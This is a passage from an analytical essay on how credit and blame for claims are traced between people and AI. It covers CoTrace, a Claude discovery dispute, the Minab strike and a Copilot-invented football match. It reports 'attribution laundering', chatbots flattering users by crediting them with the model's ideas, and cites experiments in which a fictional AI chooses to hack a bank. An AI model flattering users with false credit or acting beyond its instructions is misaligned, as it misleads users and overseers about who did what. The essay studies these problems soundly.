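| The engineer asks for a schedule | Shaping | 1 |
| The assistant asks about scaffolding | Shaping | 3 |
| The engineer insists on a single week | Shaping | 5 |
| The assistant revises the schedule | Executing | 5 |

The assistant did all of the executing and a third of the shaping, with 3 points to the engineer's 6. Counting only who stated the requirement would have given the engineer all the credit, although the engineer might never have thought of scaffolding without the question. The result also depends heavily on the model's judgment that the question and the requirement were connected. Without that connection, the assistant's share of the shaping would have been zero.

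CoTrace traces task requirements, not factual claims. Suppose the engineer had also written, "I think valve 7 was replaced in May," and the assistant had left valve 7 off the schedule. CoTrace might score the remark as context for a requirement to skip valve 7. The score would not show that the engineer had hedged the remark or that nobody had checked it. A tool for tracking claims would need to record who made each claim, how confidently they stated it, and what source they named.

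Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations that people had shared from commercial chatbots, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11% to 26% of the shaping, depending on the task, and 96% to 99% of the executing. Their share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific, and they contributed 33% to 47% of the individual requirements in the three tasks for which the paper gives figures. A user can therefore be right that the project was their idea even though the model made many of the detailed choices.

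The assistant's share of the requirements also depends on how users write their requests. In simulated conversations, with AI models playing both user and assistant, it rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. The 11% to 26% range therefore reflects how people used these particular chatbots, and would probably change with different habits or models.

### How far to trust the scores

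One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and judged 96.6% of the extracted goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels to be correct. The check covered only what CoTrace had extracted, so it would not have detected missed requirements. Six of the nine errors in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the specific requirements, but CoTrace gave the user the main credit. Such errors are rare in the sample, but they affect what CoTrace is supposed to measure.

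Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the labels. With errors in 30% of them, the models' share of the shaping changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that random mistakes have little effect on the result, but it doesn't rule out distortion from a judge that consistently favours one party. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, it found 2.7 times as many requirements and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely, so the choice between strong judges may matter less.

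Ten people who had planned a trip with an AI then rated each party's contributions from 1 to 5, before and after reviewing CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Participants lowered their rating of their own executing by an average of 1.8 points, which is the shift of nearly 2 points reported in the paper's abstract. Changes in the ratings for shaping, which is closer to having ideas, mostly cancelled out. Participants changed the rating of their own shaping by an average of 1.0 point in either direction, for a net rise of 0.2. They changed the rating of the AI's shaping by an average of 1.6 points, for a net fall of 0.4, so the analysis did not generally persuade them that the AI had supplied more of the ideas than they had thought.

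It is also unclear whether the new ratings were more accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings toward the numbers on the screen. One participant, who had used the AI's suggestions as a list to choose from, objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the thought that went into choosing. This is reasonable, because a transcript doesn't contain the thinking behind a choice.

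People who agree on what a transcript contains may still disagree about what to conclude from it. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review how other students had used AI for an assignment. They identified broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student's work a score of 0 and the other kept the original score of 100.

### When a model credits the user with its own ideas

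A transcript can contain false statements about who contributed what. *Dead Cognitions*, an April 2026 essay credited to the researcher Aaron Tuor and Claude, argues that chatbots learn attribution laundering, the habit of crediting users with the model's ideas, from training in which people choose the better of two responses. Given a muddled question, one response might tell the user that they are confusing two issues, while another might praise them for touching on an important tension and then supply the missing argument. The essay predicts that people would choose the second response almost every time.

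The essay argues this point but does not report such a comparison, count how often models wrongly credit users, or test whether users believe them. While drafting the essay, Tuor told Claude that the claims linking the habit to this kind of training were too strong.

The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues makes part of the argument more plausible, since participants claimed as their own most of the AI-assisted ideas they had written up themselves. It also suggests that people may do this without encouragement, because the researchers did not instruct the chatbot to flatter anyone. A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that credits them with its ideas or one that doesn't, and compare their source memory a week later.

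*Dead Cognitions* also illustrates how hard it is to assign credit after the fact. Its text is green for Tuor's ideas, blue for Claude's and black for shared or uncertain ones. Claude applied the colours at first, and Tuor objected to some of them. He pointed out that the colour-coding had been his idea, and that Claude had credited him with noticing a gap in the literature that Claude had found.

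An appendix lists Tuor's prompts, and in one of them he asks for the two colours, which supports his first correction. The phrase "attribution laundering" first appears there in a prompt about adjusting a title, but the appendix leaves out Claude's replies, so a reader cannot tell whether Tuor or Claude coined it. A record of only one side of a conversation can prove that a person mentioned an idea, but not that they mentioned it first.

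### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Even a complete transcript starts with the conversation, so it may not show that an idea came from the model's training. This became important in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding about viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours examining reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and found a family whose genes sit beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

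Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished work described the same patterns. He had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding." Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not demonstrate it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

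Anthropic maintains that its scientists provided only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while examining the DNA directly. The paper links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Anthropic also said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

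Whether Mestre was first and whether Claude worked independently are separate questions. Claude was restating his claim if it relied on his files. Otherwise, it originated the claim in its own decision chain, even if he had made the same discovery years earlier.

Dated copies of Mestre's drafts could establish whether he was first, but only if they describe the repeats and the partner gene, because earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Press accounts are not precise enough to settle this. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers had studied the same structures since 2022, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) mentions only the same enzymes, a weaker claim.

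The drafts could also provide evidence of copying. A shared finding would not be enough, because the repeats exist and two careful searches could both find them. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be stronger evidence. For example, a row of identical repeats has no natural starting point, so it would be suspicious if both parties divided it into units at the same unusual place, unless they had used the same software.

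The session transcripts could show how much help Claude had while working. A prompt that asked for repeated DNA near these enzymes would have given away much of the answer. Transcripts from all 950 agents, and from any earlier runs, would also show what the agents looked up and whether a person or Claude picked this family from the 20 candidates the agents wrote up.

Transcripts cannot show what Claude had learned in training. Anthropic could investigate that by letting an outside expert search the training data for Mestre's unpublished text. Claude could also have learned from his published papers, without any breach of privacy. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, for example, describes a diverse family of microbial reverse transcriptases. So even if Claude did not draw on his private files, it could still have drawn on his research.

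Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his files. If that model found the same system, the files were not necessary for the discovery. If it failed, it might simply be a weaker model.

Another experiment would shuffle the DNA beside the enzyme's gene to remove the repeats. If a model still described a row of repeats, it would be relying on something other than the sequence it was given. The experiment would show that the model can read the pattern from the sequence if it stopped describing repeats, although its training could still have influenced which part of the sequence it examined.

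## How blame is assigned when people and AI act together

If the old valve fails after the manager cancels its inspection, people at the plant will look for someone to blame as well as the source of the mistake. The manager and the engineer will be easy to find. The people who designed the assistant, bought it or connected it to the dashboard are further from the event, and the assistant cannot lose its job or pay compensation.

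### Control and blame in four accidents

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents in which many people and machines shared control but responsibility stayed with the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while in a moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because a system's design and regulation can produce it without anyone intending it.

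At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water, and someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe. Newspapers still blamed the partial meltdown on "human error," meaning the operators' error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor.

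Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which left the pilots to fly without the autopilot's usual protections. One of them raised the nose when the aircraft was stalling, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm. Airbus had begun replacing the faulty type of sensor, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

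Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but she objects to the rules that decide what counts as a failure. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, if the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

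In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian and had disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video, so she may share the blame. But people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber had chosen to rely on a person to do it.

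The fourth case is more speculative. In its announcements, Google blamed human drivers for all but one of its self-driving cars' accidents between 2015 and 2017. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. She chose all these cases to illustrate her argument, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame for automated systems.

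### Control over information

Elish writes mainly about control over actions, but a person can have full control over an action and very little over the information behind it. The manager was free to keep the inspection but did not know that the engineer had said "I think." Similarly, a supervisor who approves an AI-written report may take the blame for a claim they did not make and could not check.

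*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) draws on a common philosophical account in which a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it (the causal condition) and understood the situation well enough (the epistemic condition). The safety driver's defence mostly concerns the causal condition, since the car was doing the driving. The manager clearly meets that condition but may not meet the epistemic one. Onlookers can easily overlook this difference because they can see an email cancelling an inspection but not a missing hedge.

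The operators at Three Mile Island also relied on a false reading, but they were still blamed. Elish offers the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, as a counterexample. In the 1980s, it gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes and assigned fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless a patient reported pain. This suggests that a misinformed person is less likely to be blamed when evidence of the misinformation is available before the public decides who was at fault.

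### Experiments on causal chains

Accident histories cannot separate the effect of an operator's position from other factors. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) instead reports five studies that varied one fictional story, with 689 participants in the UK and the US. In the story, someone's exchange with an AI ends with the theft of millions of dollars from bank accounts. Participants separately rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The parties' scores did not have to add up to 100.

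The table shows average ratings from the second and third studies, with the person's score before the AI's.

| What happened | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person told the AI to hack the bank, and it did | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| A person asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| A person mentioned wanting campaign funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |
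| The AI told a person to hack the bank, and the person did | 84 / 56 | 87 / 57 | 76 / 65 |
| The AI asked a person for money, and the person chose to hack the bank | 93 / 27 | 94 / 26 | 81 / 32 |

When one party chose the crime alone, participants blamed that party more, whether it was a person or an AI. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction, though they did not measure perceived control directly. The story also called the person who ordered the hacking "malicious," which probably increased the blame that person received.

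The third row is the most worrying for the engineer. The person in that story had only told the AI about his political ambitions and his wish to fund a campaign, but participants still gave him 49 points of blame. They may have been reluctant to leave the only human in the story blameless.

In the fourth study, the story added a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. Ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI barely changed. In the fifth study, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. With this division, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28 when the AI had chosen the crime. The participants were recruited separately for each study, so differences between the groups may explain part of these changes.

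The experiments do not include anyone in the manager's position. Every human who carried out the theft knew it was a theft, but the manager acted on a false claim that looked true. The results are therefore better evidence of how people might compare the engineer with the assistant than of how they would judge the manager.

### When an AI takes a person's blame

*AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) reports an early experiment in which blame moved away from a person. Students messaged a partner to agree on who should get places in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and, in some conversations, refused to agree. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which suggested AI-written replies. The researchers analysed 98 of the 113 conversations.

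After a failed conversation, students who had used WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility, while those who had used Allo gave their partner 64.0%. Their own share hardly changed. They assigned the remaining 16% or so to the AI on average, but only 7.5% once the researchers trimmed the extreme answers, so a few students must have blamed it heavily. The partner had never used a suggested reply, so students were blaming the AI for a person's behaviour, the reverse of Elish's cases.

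Each of these groups had only 24 students, and the questionnaire offered the AI as an option only to those who had used Allo. The partner's share may be lower partly because of this extra option. The later studies discussed here examine related questions but do not repeat the experiment.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the result. In two studies with 399 people in total, the researchers labeled some messages as written with AI's help. Participants took a labeled apology as weaker evidence that its sender was warm, and a labeled message blaming the reader as weaker evidence that its sender was cold. Students who thought that an AI might have shaped their partner's messages could likewise have drawn weaker conclusions about the partner. However, the researchers measured judgments of character,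 not responsibility for a failure.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a person more responsible for a team's error when the teammate is an AI instead of another human. Four studies with about 1,800 participants described a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point slider and gave the employee 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they had to imagine being the employee, though in one study they gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

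These findings can be reconciled because the AI had a different role in each study. Hohenstein and Jung added an AI to a conversation between two people, which gave the students another party to blame. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human colleague with an AI, which removed a person who could have shared the blame. At the plant, an assistant that takes over a colleague's job of checking handover reports might therefore leave the engineer with more blame, while an assistant added to the existing staff might take some blame from everyone.

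### What moves blame toward the person or the AI

Blame seems to depend heavily on evidence about who made the error. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. People put more blame on whichever one had erred, human or machine, and on the human if both had. Participants in the bank studies, who did not know which team member had erred, also tended to blame the human more. A record of who did what could therefore help a person most in ambiguous cases.

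Perceived freedom may also affect blame. In one of the bank studies, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in the employee's responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so the result does not prove that the perceptions caused the rise.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human had the option of taking control, even without the time or ability to use it. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes one experiment, in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic. They condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode, although they still considered the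 manufacturer more liable. The researchers found the same pattern in scenarios about surgery, X-rays and investment. Similarly, people might blame an engineer more for an AI's mistake in a report if there was a button marked "Edit before sending", even if the engineer was at the end of a shift and had no time to read the report.

People in that position may not feel responsible themselves. Faas and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone and choose what to do in ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, depending on their group, and the last flight crashed whatever the participants did. Participants with one action felt less responsible than the others, even though they could formally reject it. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A supervisor who can only approve a report might feel little responsibility for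 it and still receive a lot of blame, although none of the studies described here tested both judgments in the same setting.

The way the question is asked can also change the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which people who saw an AI as humanlike blamed the company involved less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. A finding that blame shifted from the company to the AI may therefore mean only that participants had a fixed amount to distribute.

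Courts have to divide fault, and they cannot assign any to an AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. About 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one case. After learning that this was not legally possible, they had to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

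In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user, the victim or both instead of the company. This figure is based on the assumption that the company should have absorbed all of it. Suppose a juror initially gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the AI is removed and the other shares are scaled up to total 100%, the victim gets about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The victim and the user then receive more fault even though the juror thinks no worse of them. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra fault going to the user or the victim in 27% of verdicts.

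Among parties that had contributed to the harm without intending it, jurors usually assigned more fault to those they thought had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it. The party that ranked higher on these two factors received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault.

### The duty to check

A professional could object that none of this excuses a person who signs a document. The signer has accepted a duty to check it, and readers rely on the signature when they cannot check for themselves. If signers could blame the software for anything they overlooked, readers would have little reason to rely on their signatures. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way.

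The usual reply is that supervisors need the means to carry out this duty. They need time to read the report, access to the engineer's original remark and the maintenance records, and authority to delay the decision if something is missing. If the plant expects a supervisor to approve forty reports in ten minutes, the supervisor can't check them but can still be blamed. The jurors' reasoning supports this reply, because they considered a party's capacity to prevent harm as well as its obligation. Faas and colleagues also warn against giving overseers "pseudo-choices" that cannot change the outcome.

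The reply doesn't excuse every signer, however. A supervisor who has no time to check can refuse to sign, or can write "not checked" next to the signature. One who signs without comment originates the false impression that a check took place. How much blame this deserves depends on the consequences of refusing. A supervisor who would have lost their job has a better excuse than one who would have had to send an awkward email.

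The manager in the valve case has a weaker excuse than the supervisor with forty reports. Nobody forced the manager to cancel the inspection that day, and calling the engineer would have revealed the doubt. The unhedged sentence gave the manager no particular reason to call, but the decision to cancel a safety inspection arguably did.

### What naming the originator would change

If the dashboard had read "The engineer thinks the valve was replaced in May," the manager would have known that the claim was uncertain and whom to ask about it. That might have prevented the mistake. But if the manager had cancelled the inspection anyway, the manager would have been more to blame, having known about the uncertainty.

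If the plant had kept the engineer's words only in a log, the manager would still have seen the same unqualified sentence, but investigators could later have established that the engineer had expressed doubt and that the assistant had removed it. They could then have asked who set up the assistant, whether anyone had tested if it removed expressions of doubt, and why the dashboard displayed its sentences without a source. The answers might have led to people nobody would otherwise have considered, like the developer in Carro and Lagnado's story.

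The log would not be enough to decide how to divide responsibility among those people. It would not show whether the plant should have allowed one sentence to cancel an inspection, or whether the assistant's supplier had warned the plant about such errors.

Naming the originator could create a new moral crumple zone. The engineer's name would come first in the log, and the engineer was the assistant's user. Some mock jurors who first blamed an AI later shifted that blame to its user. Engineers who expect to be blamed may stop telling the assistant anything they are unsure of, and the next shift would then miss warnings as well as guesses.

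## What incident investigations found about the origin of false claims

Air accident investigators also depend on people who may fear blame. A pilot who expects their statement to be read out in court has reason to leave things out, and investigators who never learn about a confusing display cannot recommend changing it. This is one reason to keep safety investigations separate from liability proceedings. The separation also keeps an investigation from stopping too soon. At the plant, someone looking for a culprit can stop at the manager who cancelled the inspection, but someone trying to prevent a repeat also has to ask why the sentence the manager saw did not include "I think".

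Investigators reconstruct what each participant knew at each moment because, after a failure, the warning signs seem obvious, including those that nobody involved could have seen. For a false claim, the reconstruction is a timeline of messages that records who received each one, how it was worded, and what else that person could have checked. A court or disciplinary panel may need the same timeline later, because whether someone lied or was reckless also depends on what they knew.

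Outsiders can do only part of this work while an investigation's findings are secret, as the findings on a US missile strike on an Iranian school still are.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the attack killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, and that the school was clearly identifiable (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks.

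The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its report by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Lawmakers say that a general from outside US Central Command, which oversees operations in the region, submitted a first version in April and that the command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, members of Congress called for the report's release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg story that the nearly finished report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target therefore comes from unnamed officials.

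The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which is based on officials involved in the review and summarized in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Satellite images suggest that by 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base next door, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. Staff still entered the old record into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders manage targets. The site then became a recommended target for the first day.

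On this account, the outdated item was a database record rather than an informant's report, since human intelligence from southern Iran was thin. The claim that the compound was military may well have been true when somebody entered it, but it became false when the site changed, and the record still looked as certain as before. A planner could have learned the record's age from a date on it, but would have needed a fresh look at the site to find out that it was wrong.

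At least one analyst did re-examine the site and noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The remarks never reached the people who prepared the strike. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

Maven probably restated the claim that the site was military rather than originating it. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied on Maven too heavily, expecting it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they expected this. If Maven did not check for these problems, it would have given no warning whether the site was a barracks or a school. The lack of a warning was then not evidence for either, but it would have reassured a planner who thought Maven did check.

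A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The feature suggests that software could have helped, but it does not show that Maven malfunctioned in February.

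The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency." If staff were already dismissing warnings, it is hard to see why they would have waited for Maven to warn them, unless the alerts appeared in another system or to other people. If nobody received a warning, the military needs a better check, but if somebody overrode one, it needs a rule about who may do so and a record of their reasons.

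Either version could be true without AI having introduced the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. This is compatible with Bloomberg's later account if people made the mistake and then trusted software to catch it. Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that an image and initial intelligence are "just the start" of assessing a target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

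Speed may have mattered in Minab. Attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time to confirm targets. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such team in the Defense Department reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

These reports may not independently confirm one another. Torpey's article in Gizmodo and O'Connor's in Newsweek may both repeat Bloomberg's finding about overreliance on AI. CNN did its own reporting, but its three sources could include some of Bloomberg's officials, or other people who had read the same draft. If the Pentagon published its report, readers could compare these accounts with the review itself, although the review could also be mistaken.

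Accounts differ on who was to blame. In March, President Trump said that Iran had hit the school, but evidence from the UN mission and US officials indicates that it had not. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed their own side's data and habits as well as its trust in Maven, while Palantir pointed to the people who supply the data. The UN mission held the United States responsible as a state. It concluded that those who directed the strike were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

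The last finding shows why the timeline matters even to investigators who assign liability. The analyst's 2019 remarks are weak evidence that anyone planning the strike knew of the risk, because the planners never received them. Alerts that officials saw and dismissed would be much stronger evidence.

### The football match that never took place

In Minab, software reportedly passed on a record that people had made. In a British case from 2025, the false claim appears to have started with an AI system.

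On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies discuss event safety, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this. In a written report to the group for a further meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place.

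The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by a committee of MPs, documents how the force's explanation changed:

- On 1 December, Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the committee that the claim came from "social media scraping." He denied that it came from an AI search.
- On 6 January 2026, he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search.
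- On 12 January, he wrote to the committee that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and apologized.

The police inspectorate separately reached the same conclusion. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief inspector of constabulary reports that Guildford told inspectors the force had not used AI for the report. But another interviewee from the force told them "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search, and called it an AI hallucination.

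According to a letter from the force, published by UK Parliament, an intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September 2025 to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, the officer who later prepared the report, received the results by email the same day. Another officer had run a Google search. This may help explain why the wrong account survived so long, since anyone at the force who mentioned Google would have been describing a real search.

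If the manager asked only when the club had last played in the UK, Copilot originated the claim, because it introduced both West Ham and the date. If the question already mentioned West Ham, the manager originated at least part of the claim. An investigator would therefore need the exact prompt as well as the answer. The silver commander then restated the claim in the report, and senior officers endorsed the claim by approving the report.

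The committee had to work out what Guildford knew on 6 January to decide whether he had misled it. It found that people within the force had disclosed the use of AI by then but nobody had told him, so he had not misled the committee intentionally. It still criticized him for "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity," because MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. He therefore had good reason to ask who had run the search and with what tool.

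Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, presents AI errors as a cause of the ban, but the dates support this only in part. The group decided on 16 October, about a week before it received the report with the invented match, and the force's briefing that day did not mention the match. However, the silver commander had received the Copilot results almost six weeks earlier, and Cooke assumes that the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation. A police letter to the group's chair on 10 October also contained questionable claims about other events, some of which came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee. AI is therefore more likely to have influenced the original decision through that letter than through the invented match.

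The other claims concerned violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which the force described as the "tipping point" for its recommendation. The table compares some statements in the 24 October report with what the inspectorate found.

| Police report | Inspectorate's finding |
|---|---|
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
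| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The committee describes the report's false claims about the fans as "partly AI-generated" without identifying which ones, so they can't all be attributed to Copilot. The figure of 5,000 officers probably came from a person, but there are two accounts of its origin. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. If so, someone attached a real number to the wrong city. Guildford told the committee that the figure was a "professional assumption" and, if that is right, the report presented a guess as a fact. According to the force's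 own records, the Dutch had given it a different figure, about 2,000.

An accurate record of the conversation might have settled this. The two forces met online on 1 October, but nobody recorded the meeting. The British officer who attended made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Inspectors read the email but could not establish what the Dutch police had said or how the officer had understood it, because the documents and the participants' accounts differed. The email restated the notes, and without them nobody can tell what changed between the two.

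A non-specialist could have caught every false claim in the table. The force had already assessed official Dutch reports that correctly described who ended up in the canal, and a list of past fixtures would have shown that the match never took place. The force also had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the report's material did not go through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report.

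People outside the force also had chances to check the intelligence. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence. The safety advisory group had asked the police for a clearer justification on 9 October, and for a written report after making its decision. The committee concluded that the group gave the police an opportunity to "further harden" the evidence instead of testing it. Asking for more justification can easily have this effect when the people answering have already committed to a conclusion.

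Cooke attributed the errors mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. He found that the force had overstated the Maccabi fans' share of the disorder, but found no sign of malign intent or antisemitism in its recommendation. On this view, Copilot supplied a false detail to officers who were already inclined to accept it, so banning AI would not have fixed the report.

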